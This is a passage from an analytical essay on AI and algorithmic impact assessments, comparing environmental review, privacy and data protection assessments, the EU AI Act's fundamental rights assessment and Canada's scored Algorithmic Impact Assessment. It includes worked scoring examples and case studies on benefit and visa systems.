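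Part of Selbst's answer is for assessors to ask open questions, such as why the developers chose their data and what effects they expect from it. These can bring out information that the regulator would not have thought to ask for. A fixed questionnaire can cover only the problems its designers already know about. Selbst illustrates the danger of relying on fixed questions with a satirical paper by Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin. They imagine an algorithm that selects elderly people to be turned into food, and use existing audit frameworks to certify it as fair, accountable and transparent. An auditor who checks only for bias in how the algorithm selects people will pass it.

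Selbst also separates two aims of impact assessment. The first is to make developers consider social effects early enough to change the design. In the published article, Selbst expects this to work only in organisations that feel a social obligation, not in those that merely comply. The second is to record what the developers decided and why, which he thinks can justify the assessment "regardless of organizations' motivations". Under this view, an assessment that failed to predict a harm may still have been worth doing, because investigators can search the record for the choice that caused the harm and legislators can then write a better rule.

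This is a good answer to Sandvig, but it depends on honest records. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies can be liable for ignoring dangers they knew about, which gives them a reason not to find out. They compare the release of Facebook's internal research on Instagram, which suggested that some features caused emotional harm to younger users, with the history of the tobacco companies. They also report that some researchers worry the scandal will discourage such studies. A developer who fears a lawsuit will write careful, empty answers to open questions, and these are harder to catch than a false answer to a yes-or-no question. Selbst accepts that assessments will probably not be effective enough to be the final word on policy, that facial recognition may call for stricter rules immediately, and that reformers who settle for a weak law may not get another chance.

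### How environmental justice entered the process

Environmental review has come to cover impacts that its first users seldom considered. Plaintiffs traditionally challenged projects over water, air and wildlife. Later they began to add claims that agencies had failed to consider the effects on poor and minority residents, according to *State Laws Provide New Pathways* (2021). Data & Society credits litigation, legislation and scholarship with widening the range of impacts considered, which can now include the unequal distribution of harm. A 1994 presidential order also directed federal agencies to address their work's effects on poor and minority groups.

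Reisman and colleagues cite a highway dispute in Corpus Christi, Texas, where residents of a historically Black neighbourhood objected that the environmental assessment had failed to anticipate that the road would segregate them further. The dispute ended in a multi-million-dollar settlement. Reisman and colleagues use the case to show why communities need a chance to comment before a decision. It is less useful as evidence of how judges treat such assessments, because no court ruled that this one was inadequate.

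*State Laws Provide New Pathways* calls environmental justice claims under the Act "largely unsuccessful" in court, because the Act requires agencies to take a hard look at a problem but not to do anything about it. The failed lawsuits could still have widened the assessments. An agency that writes nothing about a neighbourhood's history risks losing in court for failing to look, and adding a few pages on the subject reduces that risk with little effort. This record therefore supports the claim that outsiders can add a harm to the template, but gives much less reason to think that they can change what gets built. The additions can also be reversed, as when President Trump revoked the 1994 order in January 2025.

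Access to the courts still gives outsiders influence they lack elsewhere. Issues in Science and Technology's *What We Learned From 25,775 Environmental Lawsuits* found that advocacy groups influence federal environmental policy through lawsuits much more successfully than companies or the government do, while companies and industry associations dominate lobbying on energy. If AI impact assessments omit access to the courts, outsiders will lack the means of influence that has worked best for them.

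Reisman and colleagues kept a role for the courts in their proposal, but in practice a plaintiff in an American federal court needs standing. The plaintiff must show a concrete personal injury that has happened or is about to happen, that the defendant caused it, and that the court can remedy it. Metcalf and colleagues explain that under Supreme Court rulings from 2013 and 2016, neither the fear of harm nor a "bare" violation of procedure is enough. A resident can point to the noise and fumes from a highway, but someone passed over by an algorithm may not know it happened. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a lawyer who brought a complaint over Facebook job advertisements that employers could show only to men: "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing."

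A legal challenge to an algorithm can depend on documents. Black video makers sued YouTube for restricting their videos and cutting off the income from them, and the court dismissed the case. Metcalf and colleagues argue that without records of how the filtering worked, nobody could properly judge the claims. In Europe, by contrast, drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola used data protection law to make the companies disclose data about the drivers' pay, assignments and suspensions. A statute that gave the American public a right to see and contest assessments would help, but under the 2016 ruling, a missing or careless assessment might still not count as an injury in federal court. Some state laws already provide standing for particular harms, such as the misuse of biometric data in Illinois.

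Selbst is less sure that private companies' assessments should be public. He expects secretive technology companies to resist publication and to write vague reports if they are forced to publish. Regulators could read the full documents in private and publish what they learn, although he accepts that secrecy makes it easier for companies to capture their regulator. He also doubts that public comment works well, since a single round allows no real exchange and community groups often lack the technical and legal expertise to take part. These criticisms are fair, and private review may well produce franker answers about harms that regulators already recognise. But the residents of Corpus Christi raised a harm that the highway's assessors had missed. If only the company and the regulator can read an assessment, people like those residents cannot find out what it omits.

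### The model in 2025 and 2026

The environmental model still circulates. Katyal's 2019 article, which was back online in January 2026, proposes a "human impact statement" for private companies. This addresses one gap in the 2018 scheme, which covered only public agencies. Katyal also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, who might reveal evidence that a company left out of its statement. But the proposal relies on companies to examine themselves, because Katyal judged legislators too reluctant to act. It therefore lacks the outside challenge that helped to widen environmental review. A company's statement about its own system would also reveal little about the combined effect of many companies using the same model.

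Environmental law has begun to affect AI directly through the construction of data centres. Batt (2026), in *Environmental Lawsuits Present Roadblock for the AI Data Center Boom*, reports that in May 2026 a county court in Minnesota temporarily stopped construction of a data centre of more than 100 acres. Environmental review suits data centres well because they have a site, a builder and neighbours with standing to sue. But it gives those neighbours no comparable way to contest how the models run there will affect people elsewhere.

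## Privacy assessments as the model for AI and fundamental-rights assessments

In 2002, Congress required federal agencies to conduct privacy impact assessments. It copied the outline of environmental review but left out the stages at which outsiders can intervene. Bamberger and Mulligan, in *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, describe the process as "roughly modeled" on the National Environmental Policy Act. But an agency doesn't have to invite comments on a draft, and when a privacy group requested some drafts under freedom of information law, a federal court let the agency withhold them. When the study appeared in 2008, nobody had challenged a privacy assessment in court.

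European lawmakers later made a similar assessment compulsory for both companies and governments, and the EU AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) builds partly on it. Each law gives a short list of what its assessment must contain, so readers can see which items the AI Act kept, added and dropped.

### Two departments and one radio chip

The American statute requires little. *Modernizing Privacy Risk Assessment*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes it as only a slight expansion of an older duty to publish a flat description of each system. Guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget went further, telling agencies to identify threats to privacy, discuss alternatives and ways to reduce the risks, justify the final design, and record which choices they had made because of the assessment.

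Bamberger and Mulligan compared how two departments applied these rules to the same technology, a chip that a machine can read by radio. The State Department wanted to put one in US passports to hold the traveller's photograph and the details on the data page. Its seven-paragraph assessment did not mention radio chips, name a privacy risk or discuss an alternative. Yet its staff had been discussing "skimming", in which a stranger reads the chip without the owner's knowledge, since January 2003. The department did not order tests for it until February 2005, several months after finishing the assessment. Amid criticism, it added shielding to the cover, a locking code and encryption, and the launch slipped by a year. It never examined whether a radio chip was the right choice.

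The Department of Homeland Security planned to put similar chips in the forms that foreign visitors carry across land borders, as part of the US-VISIT programme. Each chip would hold only a number linked to a database. The department's two assessments ran to eight and 33 pages and covered how the data would flow, who could see it, what might go wrong and what the department would do about it. The chief privacy officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, met privacy and immigration groups, and the later assessments and the final design took up points they had raised. The department did more than it had to, because the guidance let agencies decide whether to assess data about foreigners.

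In 2007 it abandoned the chips because they could not serve their main purpose, tracking who had left the country. Bamberger and Mulligan believe the privacy assessment greatly helped the scrutiny that led to this decision, although the poor test results alone might have been enough.

Both departments followed the same law and guidance, so the template can't explain why their assessments differed so much. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the difference mainly to the people involved. Kelly reported directly to the secretary, hired technologists as well as lawyers, placed privacy staff inside the operating units and helped set up a committee of outside experts that questioned officials every quarter. The State Department gave responsibility for privacy to an assistant secretary who had many other duties.

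Two cases aren't enough to show how much each of these factors mattered. Good staff also did not make the whole department careful. Government figures from the period show that Homeland Security lacked a compliant assessment for 76% of the systems that needed one. When Kelly left, the post stayed empty for ten months and then went to someone with much less experience in privacy policy. The comparison is also limited to how closely agencies examined privacy, the one harm that a privacy form covers. Staff as good as Kelly's might still have missed other harms.

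### Article 35 as an algorithmic impact assessment

The European version covers more harms. Under Article 35 of the GDPR, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) when its use of personal data is likely to create a "high risk to the rights and freedoms of natural persons" (as quoted by the computing society ACM). Those rights include equal treatment and free expression as well as privacy.

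Suppose a city council wants software to judge whether people still qualify for housing benefit. Its DPIA must have four parts:

- a description of the processing, including which records the software uses and for what purpose
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, which might consider whether staff could find as many outdated claims by checking a random sample
- an assessment of the risks to claimants, such as a leak of their bank details or a wrongful loss of benefit
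- the safeguards, such as encryption, early deletion and an officer who reviews each decision

Where appropriate, the council must also ask claimants or their representatives for their views. If a high risk remains despite the safeguards, the council must consult the data protection regulator before starting.

Kaminski and Malgieri (2021), in *Algorithmic impact assessments under the GDPR*, argued that the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) could serve as an algorithmic impact assessment. Article 35 requires a DPIA when an organisation systematically evaluates people by automated means and bases significant decisions on the results, which describes many of the systems that had worried critics of algorithms. They also connected the DPIA to the rights that the GDPR gives individuals over automated decisions. A council that has examined its software for a DPIA can use what it learned to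 explain the software at several levels, from how it works in general to why one claimant lost money. Kaminski and Malgieri accepted that the DPIA had weaknesses, including that the law does not require organisations to publish it, and called for a model version designed for algorithms.

Their argument works for much of what could go wrong with the housing software. Suppose it wrongly stops benefit for 4% of claimants in one poor district and 1% elsewhere. If the district has 5,000 claimants, 200 wrongly lose money, compared with 50 at the rate elsewhere. Unequal treatment is a risk to their rights, so it belongs in the DPIA. But some of their neighbours may hear what happened and decide not to apply for benefit. The council holds no data on them, and the third part of the DPIA concerns risks to "data subjects", the people whose data the organisation uses. An assessor who follows the wording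 closely would leave the neighbours out.

Some systems use no personal data. The location-based crime forecasts that Reisman and colleagues mentioned can run on the dates, places and types of past offences. If those records identify nobody, the GDPR does not apply and the police do not need a DPIA. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine campaign groups, argues more generally that harm can come from automation, from a system's design or from data that isn't personal.

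American privacy specialists have noticed the same limit. In January 2024 the US Office of Management and Budget asked how privacy assessments could better address risks that AI makes worse, according to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. The think tank Future of Privacy Forum (2024) replied that the documented risks of AI include risks to the environment, copyright and job security, and that these might need separate assessments.

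The DPIA therefore works reasonably well as an algorithmic impact assessment for decisions about identified people, but poorly for most other uses of AI. These gaps don't refute Kaminski and Malgieri, who were writing about profiling and automated decisions, but they do mean that a completed DPIA doesn't prove an organisation has considered its system's effects on society.

### What the FRIA kept, added and dropped

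Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before an organisation first uses certain high-risk systems. RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the article as the EU amended it in 2026.

| FRIA (AI Act, Article 27) | Nearest item in the DPIA (GDPR, Article 35) | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the organisation will use the system in its own processes | Description of the processing and its purposes | Covers the work around the software as well as the data |
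| How long and how often it will use the system | No separate item | New |
| The people and groups whom the system is likely to affect | The people whose data the organisation uses | Can include people with no data in the system |
| Specific risks of harm to those people and groups | Risks to the rights and freedoms of data subjects | Wider set of people; draws on information from the system's maker |
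| Human oversight | No separate item | New, though other GDPR rules cover fully automated decisions |
| What the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints | Measures to address the risks, including security | Adds what happens after a failure |
| No item | Necessity and proportionality | Dropped |
| No item | Views of the people concerned, where appropriate | Dropped |

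Four of the six FRIA elements have a counterpart in the DPIA, and two are new. The changes deal fairly well with the housing case. The system is likely to affect the neighbours who never apply, so the council should list them as an affected group, and a complaints procedure would help the 200 people who wrongly lose money.

Dropping the necessity test is harder to justify. The council could complete all six elements without considering whether a random sample would work as well as the software. It will also have to assess necessity in a DPIA, but only for the data processing, which is a narrower question than whether the council should automate the decision.

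The FRIA also applies to fewer organisations. Article 27 covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. A private employer that screens applicants with high-risk software does not have to complete a FRIA, although it will almost certainly need a DPIA. The company with the companion chatbot would also normally fall outside Article 27. For many private uses of AI, the law requires a DPIA but not a FRIA, so Kaminski and Malgieri's proposal to make the privacy assessment work better for algorithms remains useful.

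### Copying answers from the DPIA

Many organisations that owe a FRIA will already have a DPIA for the same system. In the original Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* reproduces, the FRIA "shall complement" the DPIA where the DPIA already meets one of the duties. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, changed this by letting organisations refer to the relevant sections of their DPIA or paste them into the FRIA. It also postponed the rules for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because, according to the text on EUR-Lex, standards were late and national authorities were set up late.

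EDRi accepts that copying can avoid pointless repetition, but worries that organisations will claim their DPIA covers everything and skip all or part of the FRIA. The amended article gives some protection because it lets an organisation copy a section only where the DPIA already meets the FRIA duty. The council does not meet that duty if it pastes "current claimants" into the part about affected people. The mistake is still easy to make, because the pasted answer is accurate but incomplete, and an official who doesn't know the city might not notice that anyone is missing.

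That official will work for a market surveillance authority, to which organisations must send the completed form. EDRi objects that under the Omnibus, bodies that protect fundamental rights will rely more on these authorities to get documents, unless another law gives those bodies direct access. The people best placed to notice a missing group may therefore see the assessment late.

### A privacy regulator writes a rights assessment

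Catalonia has gone further than most places in joining the two assessments. Its combined form, the *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, is 64 pages long. It opens with shared sections for describing the project and determining which assessments it needs. The DPIA then fills 40 pages and the FRIA five. Data security takes up 18 pages, while the DPIA's "Risks to people" section takes up about two. The first yes-or-no question about any project is whether it uses personal data.

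These proportions fit EDRi's claim, made without figures, that the vast majority of organisations concentrate on data security in their DPIAs. But page counts are a crude measure of attention. The GDPR gives people separate rights to see, correct, delete and move their data, and the form has a heading for each, so some of the length comes from the law. The FRIA pages consist largely of tables for rating a harm's probability, exposure and gravity, and the effort needed to reverse it, which an assessor could fill in again for every right at stake. The form also includes questions about effects on third parties and about non-personal data, neither of which a strict reading of Article 35 would require.

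The FRIA was kept short partly on purpose. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, reports that the Catalan Data Protection Authority presented a stand-alone FRIA method in January 2025, along with assessments of four real cases. The university whose professor led the work said the cases showed that assessors didn't need long checklists. In October 2026 the authority released free software for the method. The user describes the system, selects the rights it could affect, rates four aspects of the risk to each, and rates them again after choosing safeguards.

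The Catalan data protection authority endorsed a method organised around rights in general, which suggests that privacy specialists can produce assessments that cover more than privacy.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) explains a similar method to researchers who apply for EU funding. Alessandro Mantelero, the professor who led the Catalan work, wrote the advice for the European Commission's research department, and it carries a disclaimer that it is not official EU guidance. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) quotes its criticism of the DPIA. Organisations are already supposed to consider every fundamental right, but Mantelero argues that in practice they justify their final decision in data protection categories, which largely hides how they reasoned about other rights. Mantelero adds that analysis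 of DPIA practice shows limited attention to those rights.

If this is correct, a broad legal duty was not enough to make assessors examine the wider harms, which supports the borrowing claim over the explanation that assessors simply follow the law. But the result would be much the same if assessors were neglecting harms that are hard to measure, since an organisation can check its encryption far more easily than its effect on freedom of thought. Mantelero has also designed an alternative to the DPIA, so he can hardly be neutral about it.

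In Mantelero's method, the assessor rates the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high, based on the harm's probability and gravity, the number of people exposed and the effort needed to reverse it. Canada's questionnaire adds its answers into a single score, but Mantelero's method does not combine the ratings, so excellent data security cannot make up for a serious risk to children or patients. In one of Mantelero's examples, an educational companion robot's suggestions about values might affect children's freedom of thought. An employee with a list of rights like this could record a teenager's dependence on a chatbot under health or the rights of the child instead of relying on the box for other risks, but would still have no good evidence of how likely dependence is.

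### The Commission's draft template

On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft of the official FRIA questionnaire, which is open for public comment until 15 January 2027. According to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the Commission's AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and the questions follow the structure of Article 27. The main headings therefore come from Article 27's list, which is two-thirds adapted from data protection and one-third new, and which does not require a necessity test.

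Once the template is final, every organisation with a FRIA duty must use it, and the Commission plans to put it online as an automated tool. Its categories will therefore have more influence than they would in voluntary guidance. At present an organisation can try the Catalan method or another one, and one method may catch what another misses. If the official questionnaire omits a harm, thousands of assessments could omit it too. But a common form also lets regulators compare answers across organisations, and a single correction to the template improves every later assessment.

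### A borrowed layout with a different list

Two voluntary NIST frameworks, the Privacy Framework of 2020 and the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, show that designers can keep a privacy template's layout and replace its contents. Both divide the work into a few broad functions, then into categories and subcategories. Both also let an organisation write a "profile" that adapts the framework to its own circumstances.

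NIST's privacy and AI frameworks share only one function, Govern. The other functions are Identify, Control, Communicate and Protect for privacy, and Map, Measure and Manage for AI. In the AI framework, privacy is one of seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, alongside others such as safety, reliability and fairness, and the possible harms include damage to the environment. NIST had more freedom than the EU's AI Office because no statute fixed its list and it did not have to fit its framework around a compulsory assessment that organisations had already completed.

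### What privacy staff contribute

The best practical argument for building on the DPIA is that organisations already employ people who know how to do one. The GDPR requires public authorities to appoint a data protection officer, and public bodies are the first group that Article 27 of the AI Act names. In a small town hall, this officer may be the only employee who has ever traced how a system works, written down what could go wrong and told a manager to change the plan. If the FRIA shared nothing with the DPIA, the town might have to give the job to a beginner or pay a consultant. A shared description of the system also saves the officer from writing it twice. The Future of Privacy Forum urged American officials to avoid such duplication if they added assessments for AI.

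Bamberger and Mulligan's study supports this argument up to a point. Experienced privacy staff seem to have made the difference at Homeland Security, but Kelly had chosen people with varied training who could question a technical design. Privacy offices in other agencies had grown out of units that handled record-keeping rules and information requests. An officer with that background might complete every part of the council's FRIA correctly without thinking of the neighbours who stopped applying. A housing adviser or a tenants' group would probably think of them, but Article 27 doesn't require the council to consult either.

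The Commission could find out how much this matters before the duty begins. It invited organisations to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the draft on one of their systems. If a volunteer already has a DPIA for the same system, the AI Office could compare the harms recorded in the two documents and note who filled in each one.

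## Canada's scored questionnaire, worked through with numbers

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment adds up points to place a project at one of four levels, and the level determines which safeguards the department must adopt. The scoring rules are public, so anyone can work out how much a harm to people counts compared with other factors, such as a connection to another database.

### Six areas and 169 points

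The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the central agency that maintains the tool, sorts the 65 risk questions into six areas.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total | Level with full marks here and none elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13.0% | I |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10.1% | I |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8.9% | I |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4.7% | I |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30.8% | II |
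| Data | 16 | 55 | 32.5% | II |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 100% | |

The software converts a project's points into a percentage of 169. A result of up to 25% means Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% means Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% means Level III (high), and above 75% means Level IV (very high). If the software rounds to the nearest whole percentage, Level II starts at 44 points, Level III at 86 and Level IV at 128.

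Suppose a system got the worst possible answers on impact, including irreversible damage to people's health and rights, and no points for anything else. It would score 52 out of 169, or 30.8%, which is Level II. A system with no points for data could score at most 114, or 67.5%, so it could not reach Level IV however much harm it did. A system with no points for impact could not reach Level IV either, since it could score at most 117, or 69.2%. But a system with the maximum score in the other five areas would need only 11 of the 52 impact points to reach Level IV.

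No real project would look like this, because almost every project scores a few points in each area. Still, the extremes show that a severe harm can't determine the level by itself. Some of the 52 impact points also measure things other than harm, such as how much of the decision the software makes, whether the decision requires judgement, and whether the system's users work in a different part of the organisation from its developers.

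Adding up the points has some merit. Software that decides people's cases nearly always uses their records, so a high data score partly reflects how deeply a system affects people's lives. Departments must also test every system, monitor its results and give people a way to challenge its decisions, whatever its level. Still, the designers could have let the worst single rating set a minimum level, so that simple data couldn't offset a grave harm.

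### Where one project's points came from

Employment and Social Development Canada's unemployment insurance model scored 30 points on an older version of the form. Of these, 18 came from questions about data, nine from the impact questions, two from the consequences of not using the system, and one from the type of decision.

The department said that the model draws on several data sources, which added four points, and that it connects to other IT systems, which added another four. The form also has four ratings for effects on individuals: their rights and freedoms; their equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy; their health and well-being; and their economic interests. The department chose the lowest rating for each, which added four points in total. The two answers about the computer set-up added twice as many points as all the effects on claimants. Equality, dignity and autonomy share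 a single rating with privacy, although privacy also has several questions of its own in the data area.

Rating the effects more harshly might not have changed the result. Suppose each step up the four-step scale adds one point, so that the highest rating is worth four. If the department had chosen "very high impact" for all four ratings, its score would have risen by 12 points to 42. That is 24.9% of today's maximum of 169, which is still Level I. The comparison is rough because the current form has different questions, but it suggests that the ratings had little influence on the level.

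The easily checked answers weren't all reliable either. The department earned a mitigation point for saying that it used the information in a closed system, which the form defines as having no connections to the internet, an intranet or any other system. But it also said that the model interfaces with other IT systems. Unless the answers refer to different parts of the system, one of them is wrong. An auditor could have found this in a few minutes, but the project was at Level I, which doesn't require peer review.

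### Privacy, bias and plumbing

The older form's data questions did not cover bias or whether the data represented the people concerned. A department could earn mitigation points for testing its data for bias, but biased data did not raise its risk score.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) sets out a revised form that does cover both. Its data section has 18 questions, counting follow-ups and leaving out two that only request a description or a list. They fall into three groups:

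- six on privacy and security, such as whether the system uses personal information, who receives it and how secret it is
- three on bias and quality, which cover representativeness, bias in the training data and the accuracy of personal information
- nine on where the data comes from and how the system handles it, such as who collected it and whether it includes images

These are counts of questions, but some questions are worth more points than others. The Government of Canada publishes the tool's source code, which assigns a weight to each answer. In the example that accompanies the code, "yes" is worth three points and "no" is worth zero.

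On the unemployment insurance form, privacy and security accounted for seven of the 18 data points, and the origin and handling of the data for the other 11. Much of the questionnaire looks more like the checks a government makes before approving any IT project than like a privacy assessment. For example, departments earned a mitigation point for presenting their plan to the government's Enterprise Architecture Review Board.

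The designers seem to have chosen this emphasis deliberately. Corriveau wrote *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment* while advising the Treasury Board, before the tool became compulsory. It lists five areas the tool would score: effects on people, businesses and communities; effects on government operations; system complexity; data management; and procedural fairness. Only the first is directly about harm to the public. Corriveau called scoring "our greatest challenge" and said neither of his team's two methods was optimal. He hoped researchers at a machine-learning conference would help improve them.

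### The 15% deduction

The other 41 questions are about mitigation, meaning what the department does to reduce the risks, and are worth up to 77 points. If a project earns at least 80% of those points, which takes 62, the software deducts 15% from its risk score. A project with 61 points gets no deduction.

A project with 90 risk points has 53.3% of the possible 169, which puts it at Level III. The deduction lowers its score to 76.5 points, or 45.3%, and moves it down to Level II. The same would happen to any project with 86 to 100 risk points. A project that earns the deduction would need about 151 risk points to stay at Level IV.

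This can be reconciled with the Treasury Board's guidance that carrying out the required measures "does not alter the impact level assigned to a project". The guidance concerns the safeguards a department must add once it knows its level. Adding them doesn't by itself lower the level, but the department has to complete the questionnaire again before launch, and some of the same safeguards may then earn mitigation points. If a project with 90 risk points started with 58 mitigation points and gained four more by keeping better records, its second assessment would put it at Level II.

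This gives departments a reason to build in safeguards early. It also means that the published level combines how much damage a system could do with how carefully the department has prepared for it. A reader who sees "moderate impact" can't tell which produced the result without opening the full form. In the design phase, many mitigation questions are about plans, such as whether the system will have an audit trail. If a planned safeguard counts as much as a finished one, a department could get the deduction for work it hasn't done yet, at least until the second assessment.

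Consultation is worth at most 10 of the 77 mitigation points. A project with full marks for everything else would have 67, more than the 62 it needs for the deduction. A department must still consult its lawyers, but it could earn the deduction without speaking to anyone outside government. The unemployment insurance project consulted five groups inside government and none outside it.

### When the department doesn't know

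Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question is supposed to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard that may not exist, but not for risk questions, where an unknown danger counts as a small one. The invented privacy form for a companion chatbot had a similar rule.

Suppose a department scores 40 points, or 23.7%, which puts it at Level I. It rated all four effects on individuals as "little to no impact" because it didn't know what they would be. If the effects turn out to be very high, and each step on the scale is again worth one point, it should have scored 52 points, or 30.8%. That would have put it at Level II, where peer review is compulsory. The department could therefore avoid an outside review because it knew too little about its own system, which is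 when a review would be most useful.

The rule may exist because departments first complete the form at the start of the design phase, when much is unknown. If every unknown were scored as the worst case, many harmless projects would begin at Level III or IV. The second assessment can correct the early guesses, but only if somebody has studied the effects in the meantime. A department at Level I has fewer obligations that would prompt it to study them.

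The revised text improves a few questions by letting a department answer "unsure" when asked whether its training data is biased or represents its clients, and requiring it to explain why. But the general instruction to choose the lowest score was still in place in May 2026. If "unsure" scores higher than "no", a department that follows the instruction literally would have to claim that its data is unbiased.

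### Waiting for a visa

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses software to sort visitor visa applications from abroad, as described in its *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). The software identifies simple applications, including some from people approved to visit Canada in the past ten years, and sorts the rest by complexity. It automatically approves eligibility in routine cases, and an officer then checks whether the applicant is admissible and makes the final decision. The software never refuses applications or recommends refusal, according to IRCC's *Advanced data analytics to help IRCC officers* (2022).

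*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's published assessment with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The assessment put the system at Level II but rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". The department reasoned that the software only sorts applications, automates only positive decisions and follows immigration law.

This is a reasonable answer if the harm is a wrongful refusal. But the applicants were also worried about time. One wrote that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. Another wanted her parents with her for a birth in November. The department had refused their earlier application, and she didn't know whether to apply again now or wait until the next year. Other posts mentioned weddings, courses and job offers. Das and colleagues argue that the assessment misses waiting as a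 harm, and that automation mostly speeds up applications that were already straightforward.

The Reddit evidence is fairly thin. The researchers collected 3,227 posts from five forums in September 2025, but only about 5% (roughly 160) were in the three groups about visitor visas. They don't treat the posts as representative of applicants, and they couldn't recover deleted posts, which may have included the most sensitive cases. The posts also don't show how the software sorted any particular application, or whether the applicant would have waited longer without it. The department says sorting shortens processing times. If routine cases take officers less time, even people with complicated applications might get an answer sooner.

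The gap in the form doesn't depend on that evidence. In the 2025 text, delay appears mainly as a problem that automation could solve. A department can give a backlog as its reason for automating, or say that it couldn't deliver the service on time without the system. It can also list a clear time frame among its protections for applicants. But none of the harm ratings is about waiting, although an assessor who thought of it could mention it under health or economic interests.

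In one question that comes close, a department that applies its tool to only some clients must consider whether being left out could harm the others. But the immigration department sorts every visitor-visa application from abroad, so it would answer "100%" and the question would not appear. People who miss out on automatic approval would still count as clients to whom the department applies the tool. Their problem fits better under a later question about people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks. That question could cover a simple application that the software marks as complex, but not someone who waits a year after the software correctly marks their application as complex.

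Incentives probably explain the omission best, since a department that buys software to clear a backlog has little reason to ask whom it leaves waiting. Cost and difficulty are hard to blame, because the department already publishes its processing times and could compare each group's waits before and after it introduced the software. Simple copying from an older template also seems unlikely, because the people who wrote the form plainly had delay in mind, although they treated it as work piling up for the department.

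Familiar methods may explain another gap Das and colleagues found. The visa assessment mentions testing for gender bias, for which the federal government has an established method called Gender-based Analysis Plus. It says much less about nationality or wealth, which applicants discussed at length. One post described a friend who had C$1,500 for a four-hour layover in Canada and was refused a transit visa for insufficient funds. An officer made that decision, and immigration law allows officers to consider money, so the case doesn't prove that the software is biased, but it does suggest that people outside the department would have chosen different characteristics to test.

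The researchers also criticise the form for leaving little room for explanation, and say that only nine of its 65 risk questions require a long answer. That count of nine is probably too low. The figure of 65 matches the current form, but the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* shows that the immigration department first released the visa assessment in January 2022 and last changed the record in January 2025, before the 2025 revision. An earlier page from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gives 51 risk questions. The unemployment insurance assessment, on an older version, has 16 prompts for written answers in its risk section alone. The broader criticism still stands, because none of those 16 answers carried any points, so a department can explain a harm at length without changing its score.

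### What publication and peer review add

Departments must publish their final results in English and French. Corriveau wanted researchers and campaigners to have a standard way to compare what the government was automating, so he preferred an electronic survey to the long written assessments of the past. This has partly worked. Anyone can recalculate the unemployment insurance score, find the two answers that conflict and criticise the rating for economic interests. Researchers could study the visa system because the department had published its own account.

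Peer review added information that the visa questionnaire lacked. The federal National Research Council identified the model as a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests. It praised the approach as transparent and suggested trying more complex models, but the immigration department kept the decision trees because they were easier to explain. The exchange is public and deals sensibly with a real trade-off. But the reviewers, as statisticians, focused more on how the department had built and tested the model than on how officers work with it, so they were unlikely to discover consequences such as a family missing a birth.

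The tool has also grown. The first version, preserved on the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)* page, had about 57 questions. A later version had about 80 and took at least 35 minutes to complete, according to the government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page. The current version has 106 questions.

Some of the additions deal with harms that earlier versions neglected. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2024), a draft from that autumn, includes a question about whether the training data represents the people concerned. The text from spring 2025 adds questions on bias in the training data and on whether the department consulted the people the system would affect most. It also requires the department to say which groups would suffer the worst effects. Both texts have a new question about the environmental effects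 of building and running the system itself, separate from those of the decisions it makes. The environmental category probably came from environmental review, and the new question makes it more useful for AI. The older question about ecosystems had little relevance to a program that sorts benefit claims, but the new one could cover the electricity a large model uses.

Between the autumn draft and the spring text, the revisions also removed two questions. One was about whether the stakes of the decisions were very high, and the other was about whether the system's benefits to clients outweighed its impacts. The second would have required departments to judge the whole project, which no other question quite does.

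Kaye (2024) reports in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* that the form's users include the employment and transport departments, Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The unemployment insurance model is at Level I. The visa system is at Level II, as is an AI assistant for clearing a backlog of pay cases, described in Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*. Three cases are too few to show how projects are spread across the levels. Knowing the spread would be useful, because if hardly any system reached Level IV, the strictest safeguards would rarely apply.

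### The register of 409 systems

In November 2025 the Canadian government published its first register of the AI systems that federal bodies use or are developing. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries, from 42 organisations. Each entry has fields including the system's name, purpose, users, developer, data sources and results. One field records whether the system uses any personal information banks, which are official listings of the personal records a federal institution holds.

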